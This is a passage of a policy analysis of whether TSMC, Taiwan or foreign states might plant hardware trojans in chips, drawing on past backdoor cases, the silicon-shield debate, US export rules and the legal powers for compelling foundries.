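These cases suggest that exposure would not quickly ruin TSMC. Customers treated Cisco and Gemalto mainly as victims, which makes it less likely that TSMC's customers would leave over the actions of a single spy. They would probably demand expensive new controls and keep buying. Proof that managers had taken part would be much more dangerous, because new controls could not reassure customers who distrusted the people running them. Crypto AG is the only one of the five with such proof, and the only one whose business largely collapsed after the revelation.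 But it was already weak, and its customers could buy encryption elsewhere. TSMC's customers would find it harder to switch suppliers, at least for the first three to five years.

Customers may tolerate security risks in a chip when every supplier offers much the same thing. Since 2008, Intel has built a small separate computer called the Management Engine into virtually all its processor chipsets. It has deep access to the rest of the machine, runs even when the machine is switched off, and uses code that outsiders cannot audit. *A Survey of Chip-Based Hardware Backdoors* (Sahu, 2024) counts it as a back door that the industry has come to accept, although Intel rejects the term. Researchers have found exploitable flaws in it, but computer makers have kept buying Intel's chips.

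### Accusations without proof

An accusation can hurt a supplier even if nobody ever proves it. In 2018, Bloomberg reported that server boards made by the American company Supermicro contained secret Chinese microchips. Supermicro's shares closed 41% lower the day the story appeared, falling from $21.40 to $12.60. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied the report, and Supermicro's outside investigators found no malicious chips. Bloomberg stood by the story and published a longer version in 2021, but Sahu found in 2024 that no definitive evidence had emerged.

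Supermicro's customers reacted much more calmly than its investors. Annual revenue rose from $3.36 billion in the financial year before the story to $3.50 billion in the year that included it. By January 2020 the shares were above their old price, and the company later became one of the main makers of AI servers. Investors also probably feared spying less than the fall in the shares suggests. Nasdaq had delisted the company six weeks before the story for failing to file its accounts on time, so investors already had reasons to doubt it and little information to check the story against.

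China's accusation against Nvidia had a different kind of force because the Chinese government could tell customers what to buy. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, an AI processor Nvidia had designed for China to comply with US export rules. The regulator published no technical evidence. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors, kill switches or spyware.

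Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter to April 2025, before the US government stopped the sales by requiring a licence. In July the government said it would grant licences, but large Chinese orders never came, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter to late October. Nvidia blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China. The Chinese government was also urging companies to buy domestic processors, and remarks by American officials about keeping China dependent on US technology had caused offence. China may have used the alleged back door to justify a decision it wanted to make anyway.

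The loss did not ruin Nvidia, whose total revenue reached a record $57 billion that quarter. TSMC could probably survive a similar campaign because so little of its revenue comes from China. If the US government made such an accusation and told American companies to leave, TSMC would be in far more danger, but that would also cut off the United States' own supply of AI processors.

TSMC manufactured the H20, but the regulator summoned Nvidia, which designed it. This may give TSMC some protection, since buyers see Nvidia's name on the product and complain to Nvidia first. That protection might not last once investigators compare the chip with the layout file.

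False accusations also weaken the deterrent against real tampering. That deterrent depends on customers treating a foundry much worse if it tampers than if it is honest. If rivals or governments can cost TSMC billions with an unsupported claim, it has less to gain from being honest. Customers who have heard several unsubstantiated claims may also take a true one less seriously, especially when the evidence is microscope images only a few specialists can interpret.

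### The cases nobody knows about

The table can include only operations that became public, so the typical delay between act and exposure for all such operations is probably longer than these cases suggest. An operation from 2004 that is still secret today would have a longer delay than RSA's, but it would be missing from the table.

The list also depends heavily on Snowden, whose documents revealed the operations against Cisco and Gemalto and turned an old suspicion about Dual EC into a scandal. A leak from a Chinese or Russian agency might produce a very different list. None of the five came out because a customer took a product apart and found the change, although the cryptographers who warned about Dual EC came close. A saboteur inside TSMC might therefore worry more about a colleague leaking the secret than about a customer inspecting the chips.

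Sahu offers four explanations for the lack of confirmed chip back doors: they are very hard to detect, people can mistake them for accidental flaws, the industry is reluctant to disclose them, and inserting them is too risky for the likely reward. Only the last supports the argument that fear of exposure keeps foundries honest, since the other three would be just as true if tampering were common.

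Refusals are equally hard to see. If an intelligence agency asked a foundry for help and the foundry refused for fear of losing customers, neither would have a reason to mention it. The known cases therefore involve companies that cooperated or failed to notice, and leave out any that the fear of exposure deterred.

The companies in the table were all easier to replace than TSMC, and their products were easier to repair than its chips. RSA's customers could choose another random-number generator in the same software, and Gemalto could issue cards with new keys. A data centre full of altered AI processors would have to replace them, and for the next few years most of the replacements would have to come from TSMC.

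## Taiwan's own stake in clean chips

After a tampering scandal, TSMC could keep some worried customers by making their chips in Arizona. Taiwan would still lose factory work, tax revenue and perhaps some of the protection that the silicon shield is supposed to provide. Its government therefore has its own reasons to keep trojans out of TSMC's chips. Those reasons are stronger if the shield works.

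### The state's ties to TSMC

The Taiwanese government helped fund TSMC at the start and let it draw on the staff and intellectual property of ITRI, a state research institute, as Park explains in *Law as a Silicon Shield*. The government's National Development Fund still owns 6.38% of the company, according to TSMC's *Letter to Shareholders*. TSMC's *Board Structure* shows that the fund also has one of the ten board seats, held by the economist Chun-Hsien Yeh. One director cannot outvote the other nine and would be unlikely to hear about an altered mask. But the seat could hurt Taiwan after a tampering scandal, because foreign customers would find it harder to believe that the government had known nothing.

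The government probably gets more from TSMC in taxes than in dividends. TSMC contributes roughly a quarter of Taiwan's tax revenue, Chang and Kao reported for Focus Taiwan in June 2026, though that figure may include taxes on its staff and shareholders. In the earlier worked example, exposure cost TSMC $276 billion, of which the fund's share would be about $18 billion. If TSMC pays a sixth of its profit in tax, all of it in Taiwan, the government would lose another $55 billion. Its total loss would equal about 26% of TSMC's, before counting any effect on Taiwan's security.

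Officials also have a say in where TSMC builds. Companies already needed prior approval for investments abroad above NT$1.5 billion, and a 2025 reform extended this requirement to investments in certain regions and industries, according to the Taipei Times. The reform's Article 22 lets the authorities attach conditions, for example on national security grounds. Taiwan's premier confirmed that TSMC was the main target, according to heise online's *TSMC not allowed to produce chips with cutting-edge tech in the US*. The government wanted an "N minus 1" rule, which would keep factories abroad at least one process generation behind those at home. Most of the reform took effect in May 2025, but the cabinet was to set a separate date for Article 22 to take effect, according to Chambers' *Investing In... 2026* (2026).

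Taiwan also requires licences for exports of sensitive goods and has restricted sales to certain Chinese companies. All these powers concern technology leaving the island. They let officials pressure TSMC but give them no routine way to check whether a chip matches its customer's design.

### How a scandal would weaken the shield

*Safeguarding the Global Chip Supply* (Simov and Swanström, 2025) describes two mechanisms behind the silicon shield. China may hold back because a war would cut off chips it needs, and the United States and its allies may defend Taiwan because they need the chips too.

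China bought 53.8% of Taiwan's chip exports in 2023, according to Simov and Swanström, but accounts for only 9% of TSMC's revenue. This is partly because TSMC counts sales by the location of the customer's headquarters, so a processor made for Apple counts as American revenue even if it goes into a phone assembled in China. China therefore needs Taiwanese chips both for its own companies' products and for those it assembles for foreign companies.

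If someone found a trojan in chips used by Chinese companies, Beijing would probably press those companies to buy from domestic suppliers, as it did during the dispute over Nvidia's H20. Each company that switched would give China a little less to lose in a war. A trojan in Apple's chips would have a slower effect, as Apple moved its orders to Samsung or Intel and China's assembly plants needed fewer parts from Taiwan.

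*The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) cites the political scientist Dale Copeland's theory that trade discourages war only while leaders expect it to continue. If they expect to lose access to something they depend on, they may fight to secure it. On this theory, US export controls have already weakened the shield by denying China the best AI chips. Proof of Taiwanese trojans would weaken it further, because Beijing could no longer count on a safe supply of even the chips it is still allowed to buy.

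The American mechanism depends more directly on trust. Liu cites official American estimates that Taiwan supplies over 90% of US imports of advanced logic chips. TSMC also makes chips for the F-35 fighter. American officials worry about compromised parts from China, which makes Taiwan more valuable as a supplier they consider safe. Taiwan would lose much of that advantage if its chips turned out to contain trojans.

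The United States would still need the chips for several years, because it could not replace TSMC's factories any faster than TSMC's customers could. But its goodwill toward Taiwan might disappear much sooner. Congress could turn against arms sales within weeks, and a president who was already reluctant to fight would have a better excuse not to defend Taiwan.

The damage would also depend on who was responsible. A trojan planted by a Chinese spy would embarrass TSMC, but it might strengthen the case for helping Taiwan protect its factories. Tampering ordered by Taiwan's government would be a betrayal of the United States, which supplies Taiwan with arms.

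Taiwan's dependence on American protection could also encourage tampering. Suppose an American agency asked Taiwan to help alter chips bound for China. Officials in Taipei might think they would lose more support by refusing than by agreeing. The shield gives them a strong reason to keep American customers' chips clean, but a much weaker one to protect Chinese customers.

### The dispute over the shield

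Simov and Swanström think the shield is worth preserving, and many American officials agree that Taiwan's chips are vital. David Feith, who used to work on technology at the White House National Security Council, told a forum in Taipei that Taiwan's role in AI would be irreplaceable for the foreseeable future (Fan 2026, *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*). But he also warned Taiwan against underinvesting in its defence, which suggests he does not expect chips to be enough to protect it.

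It is hard to test whether the shield has worked. China has not invaded Taiwan since TSMC became important, but it had not invaded before then either. Simov and Swanström note that relations have deteriorated since 2016 and that Chinese military pressure has increased. TSMC's growing lead has not prevented either, though the shield could still be deterring an invasion.

Sceptics doubt that chips have much influence on Beijing's decision. The think tank Defense Priorities argues that China is hard to deter because its leaders value Taiwan so highly. *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris 2021), an article in the US Army War College's journal, points to the military balance and to the growing disadvantage of waiting, as people in Taiwan identify less and less with China. A Chinese analyst with navy connections told McKinney and Harris that China aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected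 the United States and Japan to need 24 to respond. This was one person's account of a goal, and China may be far from achieving it. But if Chinese leaders believed they could invade that quickly, America's need for chips would deter them less, because American help would arrive too late.

Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, argues that protecting TSMC's factories is no reason for the United States to fight China, a nuclear power. This argument is about what Washington should do, but Goldstein also worries that TSMC's investments could drag the United States into a war, which implies that the shield may influence Washington more than it should.

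Chips may also make Taiwan a target. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Star Hostage* (2025), the shield works only while China cannot make comparable chips and its leaders care about access to Taiwan's. Otherwise, Beijing might be tempted to cripple the West by destroying TSMC. US export controls make this more plausible, because the fewer advanced chips China receives, the more of the damage would fall on its rivals.

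China might instead want to capture the factories. To make advanced chips, TSMC needs lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, chemicals from Japan and design software from the United States and elsewhere. Pham and Scholten think China would be tempted if TSMC needed only Taiwanese inputs, but is deterred because an invader could not keep the factories running without the foreign suppliers. If they are right, a tampering scandal would do less harm to Taiwan's security, since ASML could cut off a captured factory whether or not customers trusted its chips.

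To keep China from benefiting from TSMC's plants if it invaded, McKinney and Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy them, possibly with an automatic mechanism, and that the United States plan to evacuate the engineers. Their precedent was Sweden, which threatened to wreck its iron mines if Nazi Germany invaded. Only 6% of the chips used in China in 2020 were made there, so they expected the loss of TSMC's plants to immobilise China's high-tech industries in the middle of a war. Taiwan could also announce plans to fire missiles at chip plants in mainland China.

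They did not think this threat would be enough without others, such as sanctions and armed resistance. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* objects that Taiwan's forces would need advanced chips to make missiles, so destroying TSMC would help China. It recommends a chip embargo instead. An embargo would avoid that problem but would leave the factories for China to capture, although the suppliers' leverage would make them less useful.

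### What remains if the shield is weak

To see how much the shield adds to the government's incentive to prevent tampering, suppose officials value the loss from an invasion at $5 trillion, an invented figure. If exposure raised the chance of an invasion by one percentage point, it would add an expected loss of $50 billion to the government's financial loss of about $73 billion. The table shows how much the government would need to gain from tampering to justify the risk if the chance of exposure were 10%.

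| Effect of exposure on the chance of invasion | Government's loss if exposed | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | $73 billion | $7.3 billion |
| Up 1 percentage point | $123 billion | $12.3 billion |
| Up 5 percentage points | $323 billion | $32.3 billion |

For comparison, TSMC's managers needed $27.6 billion in the original example. On these figures, Taiwan's government has more to lose than TSMC only if exposure raises the chance of an invasion by more than about four percentage points. Even someone who believes in the shield might doubt that one scandal would raise it that much.

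The top row probably understates the government's loss, even if chips do nothing to deter an invasion. Taiwan depends on the United States for weapons and diplomatic support. McKinney and Harris give reasons for that support other than chips, including Taiwan's democracy and America's position in East Asia. If Taiwan's government bugged American companies' processors and got caught, it would put American support at risk. Fear of losing that support would still discourage tampering with American companies' chips, but would do much less to protect Chinese companies' chips.

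Unlike a foreign state, Taiwan would suffer many of these losses even if nobody identified the culprit. Its government therefore has a reason to look for other people's trojans as well as to avoid planting its own. It already prosecutes people who steal TSMC's secrets, so it has investigators with relevant experience.

### Factories abroad

On 16 July 2026, Wei announced that TSMC would invest another $100 billion in Arizona, for a planned total of $265 billion. The new money is for advanced packaging and four more chip plants using 2-nanometre and newer processes, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC announces additional US$100 billion investment in Arizona* (2026). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) gives a total of 12 American facilities and attributes the investment to a trade deal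 with Taiwan that January.

The announcement added to fears in Taiwan that the island was losing its lead in chipmaking. In response, the cabinet promised to work to keep TSMC's most advanced technology in Taiwan, Focus Taiwan reported in *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026). The cabinet pointed out that TSMC also planned to add 13 leading-edge and packaging plants to the 19 advanced ones it already had there. If TSMC builds everything it has announced, Taiwan will have 32 such plants and the United States will have 12. The comparison is rough because the plants differ in size.

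Much of the American investment is still only planned. Wei declined to give a timetable, and Taiwan's economics ministry had approved only $44 billion for TSMC's American operations as of its sixth approval that July, Focus Taiwan reported. Taiwan's government can therefore still slow the expansion, though doing so would risk a quarrel with Washington.

The promise to keep the newest technology at home can be read more or less strictly. Zuhair's *TSMC and Taiwan to Pour $500 Billion Into U.S. Chipmaking* describes an "N-2" policy, under which factories abroad must stay two generations behind those in Taiwan. TSMC began making 2-nanometre chips in volume in late 2025. Read strictly, the policy would keep 3-nanometre production out of Arizona until Taiwan had moved on to a process newer than 2-nanometre. TSMC is planning 3-nanometre plants in Arizona and Japan, so either it expects to have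 that newer process before they open or the government applies the rule more loosely.

Critics in Taiwan fear that the United States will have less reason to defend the island once it can make the same chips at home. President Trump has said that the United States will have half of the world's chipmaking capacity by 2028. Focus Taiwan reports that experts call this impossible, but the claim shows what his administration would like. Raymond Greene, the senior American envoy in Taipei, argues that Taiwan will remain central to the industry, and points out that its annual chip output should almost double between 2023 and 2026, to NT$8.4 trillion. That growth shows that Taiwan can expand along with Arizona during a boom, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen if demand fell and TSMC had to choose which plants to keep busy.

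The opposing view is that investment abroad gives more countries a stake in Taiwan. TSMC's foreign plants still depend on engineers and research in Taiwan, so a war could disrupt them too. Liu thinks spreading production could help secure American support, but also reports the warnings about moving too much of it. Goldstein writes that the Arizona investment may come to seem like "a large bribe" to secure American protection. Whether it secures that protection probably depends on how long the plants need help from Taiwan, because once the Arizona plants can run and improve their processes alone, the United States will have working factories whatever happens to Taiwan.

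Factories abroad also make TSMC's interests differ from Taiwan's. If customers lost trust in the plants in Taiwan but accepted chips made in Arizona, TSMC could save part of its business by moving production there. Its shareholders might recover much of their loss, but Taiwan would lose jobs, taxes and some of its importance to Washington. Taiwan's government would therefore have more reason than TSMC to prevent tampering at home. It would also have less control over the Arizona plants, which are subject to American law.

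Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should diversify as chip sector expands overseas* (2026) reports that an American scholar has advised Taiwan to expand chip production with trusted partners while avoiding too much dependence on chips at home. Diversifying would protect Taiwan's economy if the chip industry slumped. It would also reduce the damage a tampering scandal could do, and so weaken the government's incentive to prevent one.

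### If Taiwan expected an invasion

A government that expected to be conquered might care less about the trust of future customers than about a hidden way to spy on Chinese headquarters or shut down Chinese computers on the first day of a war. On the invented figures above, a trojan that reduced the chance of conquest by one percentage point would be worth $50 billion. That is more than the gain needed in any row of the table, so tampering would be worthwhile even if exposure made an invasion five percentage points more likely.

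It is less clear whether a trojan could have that effect. Taiwan would have to plant it well before the war, since chips take months to make and longer to reach the computers that matter. Its leaders would therefore have to take the risk while TSMC's reputation was still valuable and war was still uncertain. If China found the trojan early, it could replace the chips and use the discovery as a pretext for attack.

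It would also be difficult to get the altered chips into the right computers. China's armed forces do not order openly from TSMC, and Taiwan restricts sales to companies such as Huawei. Some chips get through anyway, such as the TSMC chip that Simov and Swanström say turned up in a Huawei product in 2024, but Taiwan could hardly plan a defence around smuggling. If Taiwan altered the masks for one of Nvidia's standard processors, the trojan would also end up in American data centres. A processor made only for Chinese customers would be a better target because it has its own masks and would have few or no American users.

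For deterrence, at least, Taiwan would get more leverage from the "broken nest" approach, threatening to destroy its own chip factories, than from hiding trojans in chips. A hidden trojan cannot deter an invasion because Beijing does not know about it, and McKinney and Harris stress that Chinese leaders must believe a threat for it to work. If Taiwan revealed the trojan, China would start removing the chips, and every other customer would wonder about its own. Taiwan can announce that it will destroy its factories without having altered anyone's chips. Customers would worry about their supply, but they would have no new reason to distrust the processors they already owned.

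If Taiwan were invaded, it could in theory threaten to use trojans to shut down American AI processors unless the United States joined the war. This would be extremely risky, because the United States might respond by cutting off weapons and intelligence, and Taiwan would have turned its most important supporter into an enemy. The threat would make sense only to leaders who were already sure that no help was coming.

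Taiwan's restraint therefore depends partly on its confidence in its allies. A government that expects American help has to protect American trust, even during a war, and will need customers for its chips afterwards, so it has more to lose from tampering than one that expects to fight alone. If the United States came to rely on chips made in Arizona and adopted Goldstein's view of the war, it would be less vulnerable to a supply interruption, but Taiwan's leaders would have less reason to keep trojans out of the chips they still sold to the United States.

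## States that compel the foundry

If a foreign government forced TSMC to tamper with chips, most of the damage would fall on the company and Taiwan. The United States already puts heavy pressure on TSMC, but openly, through trade rules that decide which Chinese companies may receive its advanced chips. Because these rules only cover who gets the chips, they are not evidence that any government has ordered tampering. TSMC's compliance does show that it will give up sales to some Chinese companies to keep its access to American technology.

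### From Huawei to the Foundry Due Diligence Rule

American export law applies to factories in Taiwan through the foreign direct product rule. This rule lets the US government require a licence for a foreign product if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment, as every advanced foundry does. In May 2020 the government extended the rule to chips that foundries made to Huawei's designs. Huawei had provided about 14% of TSMC's revenue the year before, but TSMC stopped taking its orders and shipped the last chips that September.

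In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend AI processors and found a die (a piece of silicon cut from a wafer) that TSMC had made. Huawei appears to have obtained millions of these dies in 2023 and 2024 through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied doing any business with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and notified the US government. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more from the US investigation.

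In this case a customer had deceived the foundry. The US government responded in January 2025 with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which made foundries responsible for detecting such deception. Before that, a foundry had to look out for warning signs, such as a chip that combined more than 50 billion transistors with high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory in AI processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the text of the new rule, explains that a customer could easily get around this by ordering a die with just under 50 billion transistors and paying another company to package it into something more powerful.

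The rule therefore reversed the burden of proof. If a chip uses a process of 16/14 nanometres or below, the foundry must presume that it is a restricted data-centre processor. The law firm ArentFox Schiff stressed how much this mattered, because such processors were then due to need a licence for every destination in the world. The government never enforced that worldwide requirement, but it kept the presumption. A foundry could originally overcome it in three ways:

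- The designer is "approved" or "authorised". The first approved list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek, but none from mainland China. To count as authorised, a designer needs its headquarters in Taiwan or another accepted country and no Chinese parent company.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and similar destinations, and confirms that the finished part has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
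- A packaging company on a second approved list confirms the transistor count. TSMC is one of the 24 companies on that list.

The foundry must send the US government a quarterly report on each authorised designer, with the product names, the quantities sold and a completed vetting form. One question on the form is whether anyone in the deal seems to be overpaying. Authorised status is meant to be temporary, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) has given designers until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval. TSMC passes on information that it would normally keep secret, but the designers have agreed to this in advance, so TSMC does not betray them as it would by inserting a trojan.

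The bureau relied on process generation and transistor count because foundries can check both. It noted that contracts may forbid a foundry to analyse a customer's design file, and that the file doesn't reliably show a chip's performance anyway. If TSMC's staff struggle to judge a chip's performance from its design file, they would presumably also struggle to choose which wires a trojan should tap. So a state that forced TSMC's managers to cooperate might still have to supply its own chip engineers.

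Around the same time, the government added 16 companies to the Entity List, its export blacklist, partly because they might divert chips to Huawei, according to JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators*.

### The pause in November 2026

A much stricter version of the Foundry Due Diligence Rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) leaves foundries fewer ways to overcome the presumption for designers in restricted countries. The same limits apply to a designer elsewhere if its ultimate parent is in such a country, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The rule also greatly narrows the route through approved packaging companies. According to 이's *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향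 우려* (2026), the aim was to stop Chinese firms from ordering through shell companies in third countries.

TSMC reacted at once, telling staff by 20 November to halt affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtained a US licence, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters (*TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, The Straits Times, 2026). Chinese designers can generally still use the 28-nanometre and 40-nanometre processes, but without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. TSMC's guidance also calls for closer checks on customers' shareholders, packaging companies and shipping routes, even when the order comes from a subsidiary in Europe or the United States. Publicly, TSMC said only that it would comply with the new regulations as applicable.

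Another source told Reuters that some Chinese designers of AI chips had been using TSMC's 7-nanometre process until the day before. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, writes that the pause also threatens chips for phones, televisions and cars, because foundries can no longer rely on the performance that a customer states.

Taiwan may soon add its own penalties for breaking US chip export rules. News reports in October 2026 described a government plan to make such breaches a crime in Taiwan. A manager who broke the rules would then risk prosecution there, and TSMC could hardly ask the Taiwanese government to protect it from them. The plan would not oblige anyone to obey a secret US request to alter a chip, because such a request would not be an export rule.

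TSMC would probably be less willing to tamper with chips than its record of obeying governments suggests. When it dropped Huawei, its other customers knew why and had no reason to doubt their own chips. Its competitors face the same rules, and Samsung also suspended some Chinese shipments in November 2026, so complying does not send customers to a rival. Little of TSMC's revenue comes from China, and some of that comes from older processes. Secret tampering could turn its far more valuable American customers against it, and no rule would force Samsung to take the same losses.

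### What each state could threaten

A government that wanted TSMC to tamper with its customers' chips would have to threaten the company's managers with something they feared more than being caught.

| State | Lever | What it could do to TSMC | Weakness as a way to force secret tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Export law | Cut off customers, or blacklist TSMC itself | Blacklisting would stop the supply of Nvidia's processors |
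| United States | Equipment and design software | Withhold machines, spare parts and software licences | The same, unless it targets a single plant |
| United States | Tariffs | Tax TSMC's chips or refuse it an exemption | Importers and buyers would bear part of the cost |
| United States | Jurisdiction over Arizona | Use courts, searches and prosecutions | Judges and lawyers would get involved |
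| China | The Nanjing plant | Close it or seize it | It is a small part of TSMC, with older processes |
| China | Staff and their families | Detain people or stop them from leaving | Victims might confide in Taiwan's government |
| China | Blockade | Stop deliveries of fuel and materials | Nobody could overlook it |
| China | Occupation of Taiwan | Give orders directly | Foreign customers and suppliers would leave |
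| Taiwan | Its own law | Refuse permits, prosecute managers, requisition plants | Taiwan would suffer from exposure too |

The United States needs TSMC's chips, so its largest threats against the company are the least believable. Smaller threats would be easier to carry out. In 2025 the US government withdrew a standing permission that let TSMC's Nanjing plant import American equipment, and later replaced it with a one-year licence. An official who wanted something from TSMC could delay the renewal. In a December 2024 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security clarified that export controls also cover the software keys that unlock design tools. A supplier can withhold a key much faster than it can take back a machine.

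Tariffs leave similar room for bargaining. Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* reports that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, has announced plans for a broad tariff on chips, with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States. TSMC's Arizona investment should help it qualify, but whoever judges that commitment will have some power over the company.

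A threat could work without being ruinous. In the worked example, TSMC's managers would tamper only for a gain of more than $27.6 billion, and a permanent 5% cut in the company's 2025 profit would cost about that much. The comparison assumes that the managers believe the threat and expect that giving in would end it. They might instead expect more demands, because a state that had persuaded TSMC to alter one chip could then threaten to reveal the tampering. That risk gives them a good reason to refuse the first demand.

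China has less influence over the company in peacetime. TSMC's Nanjing plant makes 16-nanometre and 28-nanometre chips and has only about 3% of the company's capacity, so losing it would cost TSMC far less than a scandal. Threats against individuals are more worrying. An executive whose brother cannot leave China may care more about him than about TSMC's profits in ten years' time. But such a threat works on one person, not the company, so it is much like recruiting an insider.

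A blockade would hurt TSMC badly, since Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and stores less than two weeks' supply of natural gas. But it would be a poor way to obtain a trojan, because every customer would know that TSMC was under pressure and would suspect any chip that left the island afterwards.

If China occupied Taiwan, it could dismiss managers who refused its orders, and the need to keep customers' trust would no longer deter tampering. But Nvidia would not send new designs to an occupied plant, and ASML and TSMC can reportedly disable the most advanced lithography machines remotely. TSMC's stored files might be more useful to China than the machines. Chinese engineers could search the layouts of processors already running in American data centres for flaws to exploit, without altering any chips.

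### Whether any law could require a secret change

No American or Taiwanese law appears to clearly authorize the government to make a foundry secretly alter a customer's chip, but several come close enough that government lawyers could try to use them for that purpose.

The Defense Production Act lets the US president make companies accept government orders and put them ahead of other work. It would probably apply to TSMC's Arizona plants, but it covers making goods the government wants, not secretly changing other customers' goods. The All Writs Act, from 1789, lets federal courts issue orders needed for their work. In 2016 the FBI used it to demand that Apple write software to help investigators get into a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in, so no higher court decided how far the act goes.

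American surveillance law can require communications companies to help intelligence agencies and to keep that help secret. In 2024 Congress extended part of this law to other service providers with access to equipment that "may be used" to transmit or store communications. An aggressive lawyer might argue that those words cover a chip plant. But sabotaging a product goes far beyond giving an agency access to messages, and a court would have good reason to reject that use of the law.

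Australia has gone further on paper. Its Assistance and Access Act of 2018 lets the government order communications providers to build new capabilities, and makes it a crime to disclose the order. Providers under the act include makers of components for devices likely to be used in Australia. However, the act forbids orders that would create a "systemic weakness", and a trojan in every copy of a processor seems to be one. TSMC also has no plant in Australia for the government to threaten.

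China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist the state's intelligence work and to protect its secrets. TSMC's plant in Nanjing belongs to a Chinese subsidiary, which would be unlikely to win in court if it challenged a demand for assistance. A state could therefore compel TSMC by law most easily at this plant. The plant's processes are too old to make the best AI processors, but many cars and network devices use chips made with processes of that age.

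Taiwan can requisition factories and supplies when it mobilises for war. Its president can also issue emergency decrees, but must submit them within ten days for the legislature's approval, which makes them unsuitable for secret orders. Officials in any of these countries could instead ask for help informally, as intelligence agencies have often done with other suppliers. TSMC would have no legal duty to agree, though the official asking might have a say over its licences.

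### How TSMC could resist

Companies can easily contest a published rule together, but a company that received a secret order would have to object on its own. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025) put the American chip industry's questions about the Foundry Due Diligence Rule on the public record within two months. The rule's November 2026 revision is open for comment until 19 January 2027.

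TSMC could refuse an order to tamper with its chips and make the government go to court. Secrecy does not prevent this, but it favours the government. In 2007 Yahoo challenged a secret American surveillance order. It lost before a court that met in private, and complied after the government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. TSMC could easily afford such a fine, and would have a stronger argument, since Yahoo only had to hand over data, not damage a product.

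TSMC could also reveal a secret order. In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups. The Washington Post revealed the order within weeks. Apple then withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users instead of building a back door, and brought a legal challenge. TSMC could tell Taipei and Washington about an order from Beijing, and both would want to help. It is less obvious whom it should tell about an order from Washington. Nvidia would be furious, but it is an American company subject to the same government.

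Stalling would be easier to deny. TSMC could blame low yields, a revised design or an audit for a missing trojan. The state would have trouble checking these excuses without sending its own engineers into the plant, which more employees would notice. TSMC could not pass off a fake trojan for long, because the state could test a finished chip by trying the trigger. But no test of the chip could show whether someone at TSMC had warned the customer.

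The more people who had to know about the tampering, the more likely it would be to leak. A simple trojan may need only one person with access to the files, but an order passed through managers would involve more people, including the executives who agreed to it, probably their lawyers, the engineers who designed and inserted the change, and anyone whose checks would catch it. Suppose each of them had a 2% chance of leaking the secret every year. With five people, the chance of a leak would be about 10% in the first year and about 40% over five years. With 20 people, the five-year chance would be about 87%.

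These figures are invented, and the real risks would not be independent, because people who keep secrets together influence one another. Still, the figures suggest that a state should keep the group very small. TSMC's managers could make that difficult by insisting on getting legal advice, receiving orders in writing, and telling the board, including the Taiwanese government's representative.

### When a state would harm its own computers

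If the United States compelled TSMC to alter one of Nvidia's standard processors, American data centres would get the trojan too. A Chinese researcher might find it, and China could then try to use it against the United States. The American government would have to choose between leaving American computers exposed and warning their owners, which would reveal the operation.

American export policy makes this harder to avoid. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that the government would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar processors to China with case-by-case review. One condition is that the product was already on sale in the United States. A changed mask would therefore put the trojan in American customers' chips as well. (Another condition is that the exporter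 certifies that production for China will not divert foundry capacity from American users, so the government has an influence on TSMC's order book even when it allows a sale.)

The United States could reduce the risk to itself by having TSMC use a separate set of masks for chips going to China, but Nvidia would probably ask why TSMC wanted two sets for one product. Or TSMC could put the circuit in every chip and enable it only in those going to China, by permanently setting a tiny switch after manufacture. An inspector could then find the circuit in any chip, including American ones.

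Chips that Chinese companies design for themselves would avoid this problem, but the November 2026 rule has stopped TSMC from making most of the advanced ones without a licence. American officials thereby gave up much of their opportunity to sabotage China's AI chips at TSMC, which suggests that they either had no plan to do so or valued it less than keeping the chips out of China.

China, by contrast, is becoming less exposed to the effects of tampering with TSMC's products. Its companies have bought many processors made by TSMC, so a trojan in a standard product could hurt them too. But in 2025 the government told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. The further this policy goes, the less China would harm itself by tampering, although it still has no easy way to make TSMC's managers cooperate.

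### Pressing the designer, or asking openly

The United States would often do better to approach Nvidia. Unlike a foundry, Nvidia knows what every part of its processor does. It also writes the firmware, the basic software that controls the chip, and signs updates so that the chip will accept them. Changing the firmware requires no new masks. Nvidia could send the change to a single customer and remove it later, so the trojan need not reach American data centres.

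Nvidia would have strong reason to resist, since it earns considerably more than TSMC and depends just as much on customers' trust. But its headquarters, its executives and most of its largest customers are in the United States, where the government can pressure them directly. China has much less power over Nvidia, so Beijing may not find it any easier to compel than TSMC.

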